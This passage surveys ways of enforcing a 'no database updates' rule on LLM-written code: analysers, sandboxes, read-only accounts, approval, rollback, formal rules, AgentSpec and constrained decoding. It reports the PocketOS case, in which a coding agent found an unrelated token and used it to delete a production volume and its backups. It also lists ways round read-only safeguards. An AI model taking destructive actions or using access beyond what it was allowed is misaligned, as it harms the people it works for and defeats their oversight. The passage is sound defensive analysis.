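The analyser does not run the code, so it may be unable to determine the value of `mark_late`. If that value is always false, the report is a false alarm. If the program instead reads the query from a file, the analyser cannot determine what the file will contain, so it must either report every such program or let some violations through.

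Among static analysers, CodeQL follows data across functions, while Bandit and Semgrep mainly look for risky patterns. Several researchers have measured how well these tools detect general security flaws in code written by language models.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers check 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o for the one weakness each task was meant to provoke. They found it in 39% of them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* includes a smaller manual check, with results for 42 programs from a model that had SVEN's security training. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by three models. Their ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest result and cover only programs that worked.

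| Programs checked | Analyser | Vulnerable programs flagged | Flagged programs that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 by GPT-4o | CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| 1,080 by GPT-4o | Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| 42 with SVEN training | CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 2 of 2 |
| 42 with SVEN training | Bandit | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 |
| 42 with SVEN training | Bearer | 9 of 21 | 9 of 15 |
| SecEvalPlus benchmark | Bandit and Semgrep | 4% to 6% | 75% to 83% |
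| RiskyPy benchmark | Bandit and Semgrep | 80% to 94% | 48% to 61% |

The analysers missed most of the vulnerable programs in every test except RiskyPy and Semgrep's run on the GPT-4o programs, where Semgrep still missed 46%. RiskyPy is a special case because its designers chose tasks whose solutions analysers tend to flag. Even there, a flag was weak evidence that a program was insecure. With one of the models, 47.6% of the flagged working programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all working programs. These percentages are rough because a language model judged which programs were insecure, and two human experts who labelled a sample agreed on only 66% of it.

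Totals can hide such errors. Semgrep classed 60% of the GPT-4o programs as secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%. But its verdicts matched theirs on only 65% of the individual programs, and unrelated verdicts with the same totals would match on about 52%. The choice of tool can also reverse a conclusion. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), when a prompt asked for secure C and C++ code, the number of weakness types found by CodeQL fell from 37 to 29, but the number found by another analyser, Snyk Code, rose from 10 to 12.

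Many false alarms occur because a rule matches a pattern that is harmless, or even necessary, in a particular program. The most frequent alert on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, was about a network setting that the task required. When Lunghi and colleagues passed this alert to the models, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which typically made the application unreachable.

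A language model can check the code instead, but it may flag many safe programs as vulnerable. Among the 42 manually checked programs, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 20 of the 21 vulnerable ones but also 18 of the 21 safe ones, and Llama 3.3-70B flagged all 42.

These rates don't directly apply to a ban on database updates, which is much narrower than security in general. An analyser for the invoice assistant would only have to find where the code contacts the database and work out what text can reach those points. The company could also require each query to appear in full in the code, and reject any program that builds one from pieces. This would remove much of the uncertainty but would also reject some harmless programs.

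### Sandboxes

Some faults become visible only when the code runs. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) started with 654 Python files that neither Bandit nor Semgrep had flagged. One agent looked for possible weaknesses, and another wrote and ran attacks on them. The attacks succeeded on at least one weakness in 83 files, or 12.7%. The most common weakness let an attacker exhaust the computer's memory or processing time.

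That share is not a good estimate for ordinary code. Of the 120 weaknesses that the agents confirmed, 106 came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. The same language model also proposed the weaknesses and judged the attacks, so it may have confirmed its own mistakes. The method is also slow. The agents took almost 29 hours, compared with 77 seconds for the two analysers on all 1,355 original files.

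Pourleyli and colleagues ran the attacks in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Each program ran in its own container, separated from the rest of the computer, with no network access, at most 256 megabytes of memory and a time limit. A sandbox does not need to interpret the code, because the surrounding system allows or refuses each attempt to open a file or network connection, much as the gate in Dhuri's experiment did with web requests.

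The invoice assistant's code needs to reach the database, so its sandbox has to leave that connection open. SELECT and UPDATE commands use the same connection, so a sandbox that controls only files, memory and network addresses allows both. The company could run the code on a copy of the database and delete the copy afterwards. The code could then change anything without harming the real records, but its answers would be only as recent as the copy.

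Sandboxes also take some work to set up and run. Shinde and colleagues point out that creating a new container for every request adds delay and that securing network access adds complexity. *Every Software as an Agent* (Xu, 2025) notes that when code is injected into a running application, the sandbox must still let it use the application's functions and data in memory. Developers have to decide which of these to expose, and each one they expose is another possible route to the database.

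### Read-only accounts and transactions

The database is the best place to enforce a rule about its own contents, because every statement has to pass through it. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can give the assistant a separate account that can only read two tables:

```
GRANT SELECT ON customers, invoices TO assistant;
```

PostgreSQL checks whether the account running a statement has the necessary permission on each table. If the account lacks permission to update the invoice table, an UPDATE on it fails even if a Python program assembled the statement from pieces or a WITH clause contains it. Queries that read `last_update` or search for the word "update" still work normally. A filter that searches the generated code for "update" would miss the assembled statement and reject both harmless queries.

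The account may still be able to change data indirectly. PostgreSQL functions can run with the permissions of the person who created them, and by default any account may call a new function. If an administrator set up `close_old_invoices()` this way, the assistant could change invoices by calling it, even without permission to update the table. The administrator therefore has to review the functions as well as the tables.

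A read-only transaction closes this gap. A transaction is a group of statements that the database completes or cancels as a unit, and its read-only mode also applies to any function called within it. The documentation page for PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* command lists what this mode forbids:

- INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE and COPY FROM, unless they write to a temporary table
- every CREATE, ALTER and DROP command
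- COMMENT, GRANT, REVOKE and TRUNCATE
- EXPLAIN ANALYZE and EXECUTE, if the command they would run is on the list

The rule "no updates to database" doesn't specify whether a program may use temporary tables. PostgreSQL's read-only mode lets a program write to a temporary table that already exists but not create one. The version 13 documentation has the same list of forbidden commands without MERGE, which the developers added to the database later. They extended the read-only mode to cover MERGE at the same time, whereas a company with its own list of forbidden words would have had to notice the new command and add it.

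PostgreSQL's documentation describes its read-only transaction mode as a "high-level notion of read-only" that does not prevent every write to disk. The list of blocked commands includes COPY FROM, which loads data into a table, but not COPY TO, which can write query results to a file on the server. With sufficient permissions, COPY TO can also pass the results to another program. An assistant using an administrator's account could therefore affect things outside the database during a read-only transaction.

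The model's own SQL may also be able to end the read-only transaction. If the software passes on several statements at once, the model could write COMMIT followed by an UPDATE, which would then run outside that transaction. The UPDATE fails if the account has no permission to update the table. A read-only transaction therefore works best combined with a restricted account and a parser that rejects multiple statements.

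None of these settings limits what the assistant may read. A query that lists every customer's bank details passes because it changes no data. The administrator can withhold access to particular tables or columns, and *SQL Query Engine* returns at most 50 rows per query by default. A read-only account also blocks legitimate updates, so accounting staff cannot use the assistant to mark an invoice as paid.

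### Approval steps

An approval step could allow such updates by holding back any query that would change data until an authorised person accepts it. Developers can require this for chosen actions using a rule language such as AgentSpec, in which they write checks that run alongside an agent. In the running example, about 20 in 1,000 queries begin with UPDATE, so a department that asks 50 questions a day would have to approve about one a day. If every query needed approval, people would probably soon stop reading the queries carefully.

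The reviewer has to judge a query's effects from its text, which is hard if they don't know SQL or if the query calls a function. The software can help by running the update inside an open transaction, counting the rows it changes, and showing the reviewer a message such as "This will mark 412 invoices as paid." The database then keeps or cancels the changes, depending on the reviewer's answer. However, Shinde and colleagues consider human review impractical for systems that must run code as soon as the model writes it.

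### Snapshots and rollback

Cancelling an open transaction is the simplest form of rollback. Until the transaction ends, other users do not see its changes, and a ROLLBACK command removes them. After a COMMIT, the company needs a backup or a snapshot (a saved copy of the database from an earlier moment) to undo the changes. The audit log that Xu proposed would record what the code did, so that staff could work out what to restore.

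Rollback does not require anyone to predict which code is dangerous, but somebody has to notice the harm. If a query wrongly marks three invoices as paid, the staff may not find out for weeks. Restoring a snapshot can also erase legitimate work. Suppose the company takes a snapshot at 9:00, the bad update runs at 9:10 and somebody discovers it at 11:00. Restoring the snapshot removes every payment the staff recorded after 9:00, unless the database kept a log that the company can use to replay the good changes. The snapshots must be stored where the assistant's account cannot reach them, or the same faulty program might delete them.

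Restoring a database does not reverse anything that happened outside it. If the invoicing system automatically emails a reminder when an invoice becomes overdue, the company can restore the invoice's status but cannot take back the email to a customer who had agreed a later date. If the change triggered a payment to a supplier, restoring the database could make matters worse by erasing the record of the payment, and the company would still have to ask the supplier to return the money.

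Developers can reduce this risk by queuing outgoing emails and payments and releasing them only after the transaction passes its checks. A rollback can remove them along with the other changes only while they are still in the queue.

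## Can the rule be written precisely enough?

A rule in a prompt can be vague because the model interprets it, but a constrained decoder, a filter or a program that assigns rewards during training needs an exact test. Somebody has to turn "no updates to the database" into a condition that a computer can evaluate, and that condition may not match what the company meant.

The sentence does not define an update or specify which database it protects. The company may have a production database for daily work, a copy for testing and several backups. Some tables may exist only to help the software work. If the invoicing system adds a row to a log table every time a customer's record is viewed, a strict ban on writing would also stop the assistant from reading those records.

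### Three versions of the database rule

The first version is about the text of the code:

> Version 1: Every SQL query in the code must be a single statement that starts with SELECT.

Version 1 rejects the earlier example of an UPDATE inside a WITH clause because that query starts with WITH. It also rejects the query in the PostgreSQL wiki's *WriteableCTEs*, which removes all the rows from a table and returns a number.

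PostgreSQL also rejects an UPDATE placed in an ordinary subquery after the word SELECT. A reply in the pgsql-docs thread *Question on doc for RETURNING clause* explains that it is not always clear when a subquery will run, whether it will run to completion, or whether it will run more than once.

But Version 1 also rejects every harmless query that starts with WITH, and programmers often use WITH to split a long query into steps. The designer could allow WITH and ban a list of commands inside it, but would have to extend the list whenever PostgreSQL gained a new command, as it did with MERGE.

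Version 1 also lets some changes through. This query starts with SELECT:

```
SELECT setval('invoice_number', 1);
```

Calling setval resets the counter that the database uses for new invoice numbers, provided the account has permission. The function comes with PostgreSQL, so a review of the company's own functions would not find it.

Code can also change a database without containing any SQL. Many Python programs use a library that represents each row as an object:

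```
for invoice in session.query(Invoice).filter(Invoice.due_date < today):
    invoice.status = "overdue"
session.commit()
```

The second line looks like an ordinary assignment to a variable. When the last line runs, the library generates the UPDATE statements and sends them to the database, so a filter that searches the code for SQL finds none.

Code injected into a running application may not need the last line. In one of Xu's tests, a model tried to turn up a music player's volume by changing a variable inside the player. The attempt failed, but an application that saves its settings automatically would have stored the new value.

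The second version is about what happens when the code runs:

> Version 2: The code must not cause the database server to write anything.

This rule covers setval, the Python library and updates in a WITH clause. But it forbids too much, because PostgreSQL also writes to disk for its own purposes. If a query sorts more rows than fit in the memory set aside for sorting, the server puts some of them in temporary files. The rule also bans temporary tables and entries in the access log. Yet it covers only what the database server does, and a program can delete the disk that stores the database without the server writing anything.

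The third version is about the data that the company wants to protect:

> Version 3: When the code finishes, the permanent tables and counters of the production invoicing database, and all its backups, must be the same as before, except for the access log.

If *s* is the state of all the systems the code can reach, run(*c*, *s*) is their state after the program *c* has finished, and π picks out the protected data, the rule is

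$$\forall s:\ \pi(\text{run}(c, s)) = \pi(s).$$

The definition of π settles the questions about temporary tables, logs and which database is meant. The formula works only if nobody else is using the system, because a payment entered by a colleague while the program runs would count as a violation.

The table compares the three versions, assuming that the company has no objection to temporary tables.

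| What the code does | Company's wish | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads invoices with a query that starts with WITH | allow | forbids | allows | allows |
| Sorts so many rows that the server needs temporary files | allow | allows | forbids | allows |
| Creates a temporary table with a CREATE command | allow | forbids | forbids | allows |
| Resets the invoice counter with setval | forbid | allows | forbids | forbids |
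| Changes invoices through a Python library | forbid | allows | forbids | forbids |
| Deletes the database's disk through the hosting provider | forbid | allows | allows | forbids |
| Marks invoices overdue with UPDATE, then changes them back | forbid | forbids | forbids | allows |

Version 3 fails on the last row because it compares the protected data only at the beginning and the end. In between, the invoices are marked overdue, and the system may send reminders to customers. The company could require the protected data to stay the same throughout, but the rule would still allow false entries in the access log and changes to any database that π leaves out.

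Version 3 comes closest to what the company wants, but it is the hardest to check because compliance depends on what the code would do from every possible starting state. A program can test Version 1 by reading the code.

### Why no checker can be right about every program

Suppose somebody offers the company a checker that reads any Python program and always answers "safe" or "unsafe", depending on whether the program could change an invoice. The following program proves that it must sometimes be wrong:

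```
if checker(own_source) == "safe":
    db.execute("UPDATE invoices SET status = 'overdue'")
```

Here `own_source` is the program's own text, which a program can obtain. If the checker answers "safe", the program updates the invoices, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "unsafe", the program does nothing and is therefore safe, so that answer is wrong too. Alan Turing used the same kind of argument in 1936 to prove that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

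Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Version 3 describes such a property, and its formula is already exact, so more precise wording would not help.

A checker for all programs therefore has to fail in some way. A sound checker must answer "unsafe" for the program above, which makes the program harmless, so the checker rejects good code. A complete checker must answer "safe" and let the update through. A third kind may run forever on some programs, so the company has to set a time limit and decide what to do when it expires. When its solver runs out of time, for example, AGDecode rejects the token in one mode and accepts it in another.

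The theorem applies to general programming languages such as Python, so a company can avoid it by restricting the language. If the assistant may write only SELECT statements that read two ordinary tables and call only a short list of harmless functions, a parser can decide correctly whether a query follows the rule, but the assistant cannot write anything else.

Rice's theorem also limits only the prediction of behaviour. When a read-only account sends an UPDATE, the database only has to check one permission for one statement, without predicting what the rest of the program might do. The rule "This account may only read these two tables" is exact because the database defines every term in it, although it covers only what passes through the database.

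### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in a post on X.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. Its login details did not match, and it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the disk space on which a database is stored. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created this token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent then sent one request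 to Railway, the hosting provider:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data, and the backups went with it.

The request contains no SQL, so Version 1 would have allowed it. A case-insensitive search for "delete" anywhere in the text would have caught it by luck, but a whole-word search would not. A read-only database account would not have helped, because the request never passed through the database. Version 3 forbids the deletion, but it is easy to think of including backups in a rule after reading about PocketOS.

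When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, its reply listed the rules it had broken. The reply quoted one that began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for explicit requests. Git tracks versions of source code, and the rule's examples were a forced push and a hard reset, which can both destroy earlier work. But the agent deleted the volume through a web request, so a program that blocked every dangerous git command would have enforced this rule perfectly without preventing the deletion.

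The model's answer was based on the rule's purpose and described the deletion as far worse than a forced push, and most people would agree. The answer also began with a quote from what seems to be an instruction never to guess. That instruction is broad enough to cover the case, but no program could test whether an agent is guessing.

The agent's answer is weak evidence of why it acted, though Crane treats it as a confession. The model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a question that assumed a mistake, and generated it like any other text. An investigator could check the parts about the rules and the request against the prompt and the logs, but not the claim that the agent guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A better test would repeat the task many times in a copy of the system, with different wordings of the rule, and count the deletions.

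The rest of the record also has conflicts and gaps. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources. Crane's post mentions no such command and describes the deletion as the agent's own initiative. Crane also writes that the project had explicit safety rules of its own, but quotes none beyond those in the model's answer, so a rule Crane didn't quote may have covered deletions.

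Railway and Crane disagree about the token too. Crane describes every Railway token as having full powers. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have made the request fail, even if nobody had thought of a rule about volumes.

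Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Techzine wrote that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, but Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Railway has since added the same delay to its API. The delay applies to every deletion, so nobody has to define in advance which ones are harmful.

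### A small language for rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, tried to make rules easier to write. In their language, AgentSpec, a rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. This one covers an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before each transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member. The exclamation mark in the rule means "not", so if the recipient is anyone else, the agent has to wait for the user's approval. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or prompt the language model to reconsider.

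In the example that accompanies this rule, a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new employee might have the same name. "The database" can be just as ambiguous when a company has a production copy and a test copy. Wang and colleagues also note that organisations differ in the risks they accept. A hospital may forbid an agent to adjust medication doses without review, while a research laboratory may allow it. A standard set of rules would therefore not suit everyone.

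A database rule in AgentSpec could look like this:

```
rule @no_updates
trigger PythonREPL
check changes_database
enforce stop
end
```

`PythonREPL` is the event of running Python code. The rule is easy to read, but its meaning depends on `changes_database`, a function that somebody has to write in Python. If that function searches the code for the word UPDATE, the rule has the same gaps as a word filter. AgentSpec makes it easier to specify when a check should run and what should happen next, but defining an update is as hard as before.

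Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent. For the coding agent, they used 750 risky instructions from RedCode, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. They report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe code. This matches the counts if one excludes two kinds of risk for which the agent had not written the requested fault, since 333 is 91% of the remaining 364 programs. Of the 31 programs missed, 22 involved side channels, which leak information indirectly, for instance through timing.

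Acting as the user, the researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and approved 58, about one in six, as harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the test does not show how well the rules cover a harm nobody has described. The rule against deleting sensitive files, the closest to the PocketOS case, was never used because the agent ran no code for any of its 30 instructions.

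The second agent was a household robot, tested on hazardous tasks such as pouring water on a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With 12 rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, though its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule about pouring covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases, which suggests that a single well-chosen condition can cover many hazards. The third agent, a self-driving system, passed all eight scenarios with rules adopted from FixDrive, an earlier project that shares two of AgentSpec's three authors.

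### Rules written by language models

If writing the conditions is the hard part, a language model might do it. Voria and colleagues used a model to write test programs and could turn 62.9% of the instructions they found in rules files into tests. PurpCode automated a related task, choosing the relevant hints for each request from a catalogue of 943 weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write AgentSpec rules. The prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules. For the coding agent and the robot, the prompt also included a tenth of the risky cases, and the researchers tested the rules on the rest.

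| Agent | Stopped by handwritten rules | Stopped by o1's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | over 90% | 87.26% |
| Household robot | all hazardous tasks | 95.56% |
| Self-driving system | 8 of 8 scenarios | 5 of 8 scenarios |

The first two results for o1 are impressive for rules that took so little human work. But the test cases came from the same categories as the examples, and the figure for the robot is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 95.56% as both the share of risky cases stopped and the precision, which normally means the share of alarms that were justified. They also report a recall of 70.96%, which normally means the share of risky cases caught. So o1's rules may have missed either about 4% of risky cases or about 29%.

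Some of o1's rules followed the examples too closely. A rule meant to protect important configuration files might cover the files and folders mentioned in the prompt but miss similar ones. A model shown examples of INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE could similarly write a database rule that omits MERGE.

Other rules were too rigid. o1 turned a vague guideline against pouring liquids with unsafe results into a rule that banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. For the self-driving system, it wrote a rule that stopped the car abruptly whenever there was an obstacle within five metres, whereas the handwritten rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the model more precise requirements, but this leaves the user to do the hardest part of the work they hoped the model would do.

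A language model can also revise an existing rule after the rule has failed. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a rule that predicts when a simulated car will stay in its lane. The rule predicted the wrong outcome in 27 of 198 runs. For each wrong prediction, the method searches for the smallest change in the driving conditions that would make the outcome match the rule. It then gives the original and changed conditions to a language model and asks for a minimal correction to the rule.

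Gaaloul and colleagues tested eight model variants, and all eight produced a rule with no disagreements. However, they counted the disagreements on the same 198 runs that had guided the revision. They also found that models tended to tighten limits without justification. One model changed a rule that a quantity must be above 0 to require a value between 0 and 8, although nothing in the system's stated operating conditions supported the upper limit. Such a rule may describe only the runs in the sample, even though it looks safer.

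A perfect score here is also suspect because a rule of this kind predicts success only when its conditions hold, and otherwise predicts nothing. Narrower limits can therefore remove disagreements simply because the rule applies to fewer runs.

A clear explanation did not guarantee a valid rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got full marks for the clarity of its explanation, but experts considered only 20% of the conditions in its rule valid. GPT-5 in its thinking mode got full marks for validity but only half marks for its explanation. A manager who approved rules based on their explanations could have chosen the less valid one.

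The grammar did less than the paper's title suggests, because the prompt only asked the models to follow it. One DeepSeek variant added an extra pair of brackets, which broke the required format. Constrained decoding could have prevented that error, but it would still have allowed the range from 0 to 8, which is grammatical. The study covers one rule for one driving system, and Gaaloul and colleagues call it preliminary.

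On this evidence, language models can already save work by drafting rules for known risks, and people can catch mistakes, such as a total ban on pouring, by trying the rules on ordinary tasks. The evidence is much weaker for risks outside the examples, because the test cases in both studies were the same as the material the rules came from or closely resembled it.

### A test with independent teams

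A better experiment would give several independent teams the same system and the same sentence, "no updates to the database". Each team would write a rule that software can enforce, some by hand and some with a language model's help. The organisers would record how long each team took.

A separate group would write the test cases without seeing the rules, and the teams would not see the cases. Some test programs would answer ordinary questions about invoices, sometimes using temporary tables and WITH clauses. Others would change data through a function, a Python library, the hosting provider or a route the group found itself. For each rule, the organisers would count the harmful programs it allowed and the harmless ones it blocked.

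Before seeing their results, the teams would also judge each program by hand. If they disagreed about a temporary table, the original sentence would be too vague. If they agreed that a program was harmful but their rules allowed it, they would have mistranslated the sentence into code. Harmful programs that all the rules missed would be the most worrying, because another team's rule would probably have missed them too.

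The test would need many cases to support a strong claim. Stopping all of 300 independent harmful programs would give 95% confidence that the rule misses no more than about 1% of programs of that kind. The test would still omit any route to harm that its writers had not thought of.

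## How much working code does enforcement cost?

Any way of enforcing a rule can reduce the amount of working code. A rules file lowered Codex CLI's test score by almost a third, some training rewards encouraged empty programs, and most of the security that prefix tuning seemed to add in CodeGuard+ disappeared when the code also had to work. Researchers disagree about the effect of constrained decoding. One group reported that a constrainer helps models write more working programs, but another group tested the same constrainer and found that it usually leads to fewer.

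Their dispute is about the type rules of TypeScript, a language for web applications. These rules are unrelated to safety, but the two studies measured enforcement's effect on working code in more detail than any study of a safety rule has.

### Type-constrained decoding

The TypeScript compiler checks a program before it runs and rejects code that uses the wrong type of data, such as a number where a function needs text. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues found that 94% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. Constraining the model's output with a grammar could therefore prevent few of them.

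One of their examples is this unfinished program:

```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` takes text, but `num` is a number. CodeLlama-34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but does not compile. The type constrainer rejects that continuation and accepts `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

Mündler and colleagues built a prefix automaton to make such decisions. An automaton reads text one character at a time and moves between states. In a prefix automaton, a valid program can still be completed from every state the text can reach. If a token leaves the automaton with no state to move to, no valid program begins with that text, so the constrainer rejects the token. The states also record which variables exist, their types and the type required next.

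After `parseInt(num`, the code has supplied a number where `parseInt` requires text. The constrainer searches for operations that turn the number into text and finds that every number has a `toString` function, which returns text. Such chains can go on forever, so the search skips very complicated types. The constrainer can therefore miss a valid continuation, which makes it incomplete, but it is designed to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a continuation that cannot be completed. It also doesn't support several TypeScript features, including user-defined classes, most imports and calls to functions defined later in the program.

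Computing a full mask with this constrainer took more than five minutes for every task. The software instead draws a token, checks only that token, and draws again if the constrainer rejects it. With the smallest model, the constrainer accepted the first token drawn 99.4% of the time. Averaged over the models, the median time per task rose by 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. In new programs, type constraints removed 74.8% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. A perfect syntax constrainer would have removed 9.0% and 4.8%. Type constraints also increased the share of programs that passed their tests, by a relative average of 3.5% for new programs, 5.0% for translations from Python and 37.0%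 for repairs of broken code.

In one of the successes, DeepSeek Coder wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor, but the function returned nothing if the loop found none. The constrainer prevented the function from ending there, so the model added `return 1`.

### The re-test

Biagiola and colleagues ran the same constrainer on the same six models at three temperatures, with ten runs per setting, and generated about 104,000 programs. Unconstrained generation produced more working programs in every setting except two, where the difference was not statistically significant. At a temperature of 0.1, even the strongest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, solved fewer HumanEval tasks with constraints (72.3%) than without them (82.3%).

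Both groups ran HumanEval at a temperature of 1, so their results are comparable. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests.

| Model | Mündler: no constraints | Mündler: with constraints | Biagiola: no constraints | Biagiola: with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
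| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |

Without constraints, the two groups' scores differ by less than three points. Their results disagree because they applied the constraints differently. Mündler and colleagues let the model write freely and used the constrainer only to regenerate programs that did not compile. Those programs would have failed their tests anyway, so this procedure could raise the score but never lower it. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the start, so the constrainer could also block programs that would have worked.

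This difference affects most of the output. In the first study, only 17 of the 636 programs Qwen2.5 32B wrote for HumanEval failed to compile, so the constrainer influenced less than 3% of its answers.

Mündler and colleagues chose their procedure to estimate the effect of a constrainer that covers all of TypeScript. Their reasoning holds for programs that compile, because a complete constrainer would not reject any token of a valid program and so would return the same program given the same random draws. The first study therefore estimates what a complete constrainer could achieve, while the second measures what the existing one achieves. However, Mündler and colleagues did not compare their method with a second unconstrained attempt, which would also have fixed some of the failed programs.

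A company can follow the original procedure by letting the model write freely, checking the result, and constraining only a second attempt if the first fails. An incomplete constrainer then cannot make a good first answer worse.

Some constrained programs in the re-test failed, for several reasons. With Qwen-2.5-32B at a temperature of 0.1, 90.9% of the constrained programs compiled, compared with 98.1% of the unconstrained ones. Some generations hit the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, and the constrainer sometimes crashed, though better software could prevent the crashes. But even among the programs that compiled, 79.5% of the constrained ones passed their tests, compared with 83.9% of the unconstrained ones.

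### Three sets of programs

Biagiola and colleagues explain these losses with three sets. As before, *T* contains the valid programs and *C* contains the programs the constrainer allows. *M* contains the programs the model has more than a negligible chance of writing.

A constrainer helps when it blocks programs that are in *M* but not in *T*, such as those that give `parseInt` a number. It does harm when it blocks programs that are in both *M* and *T*. The model then has to write something it would rarely have written by choice. Biagiola and colleagues call this effect incompleteness bias, and they define the alignment of the three sets as

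$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{|M \cap C \cap T|}{|M \cup C \cup T|}.$$

The value is one only if all three sets are the same. Nobody can count these sets for a real programming language. The ratio also gives every program equal weight, although blocking a program that the model writes every day does more harm than blocking one it writes once a year. A more practical measure is the share of a model's valid programs that the constrainer rejects. Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 HumanEval programs that compiled, and the constrainer's checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

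One rejected program counts the even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions, up to a given limit. In shortened form, it looks like this:

```
function even_odd_palindrome(n: number): [number, number] {
  ...
  if (isPalindrome(i) && i % 2 === 0) { ... }
  ...
}
function isPalindrome(num: number): boolean { ... }
```

The program calls `isPalindrome` before defining it. TypeScript allows this, and programmers often put helper functions at the end, but the constrainer accepts only names that already exist. It accepts the prefix `is` because that could begin `isNaN`, TypeScript's built-in function for testing whether a value is not a number. It then rejects `Palindrome`, and the model completes the name as `isNaN`. Later the model tries to supply the missing logic in a helper called `isN`, which nothing calls. The program compiles but gives the wrong answer.

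In other cases, the model never recovered from the forced choice and repeated the same text until it ran out of time or tokens. Mündler and colleagues had also seen such loops, including one that began when their constrainer stopped CodeLlama from calling `sort` on a number, which has no such function. The model chose `toString` instead and then kept adding conversions without finishing.

The model's token probabilities support this explanation. Biagiola and colleagues used them to calculate how unlikely each program's tokens were on average. At a temperature of 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less likely than the unconstrained ones in 22% of the tasks and more likely in only 2%. Programs that ran out of time or tokens were the least likely. On tasks where both methods produced a correct program, the two programs were almost equally likely.

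### Training the model to fit the constrainer

If the constrainer cannot allow more programs, a trainer can teach the model to write ones the constrainer already allows. Biagiola and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning for the weakest and strongest of the six models. They picked the tasks, about a quarter of each benchmark, on which the constrainer's checker accepted fewer than 10% of a model's programs. Each model wrote eight programs at a time and received a reward of 1 for each program the checker accepted and 0 for the rest.

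The table shows the percentage of programs that passed their tests, at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model and benchmark | Constrained, before | Constrained, after | Unconstrained, before | Unconstrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0 | 32.1 | 35.7 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9 | 46.6 | 50.4 | 48.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, HumanEval | 72.3 | 77.6 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MBPP | 70.1 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 80.1 |

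Training recovered more than half of the loss for Qwen. For Gemma on HumanEval, the gap closed almost entirely because the unconstrained score fell, so training produced no gain there. The reward did not depend on whether a program worked, and Biagiola and colleagues think this made Gemma more likely to write code that passes the type check but fails its tests. Some of the evaluation tasks were also in the training data, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

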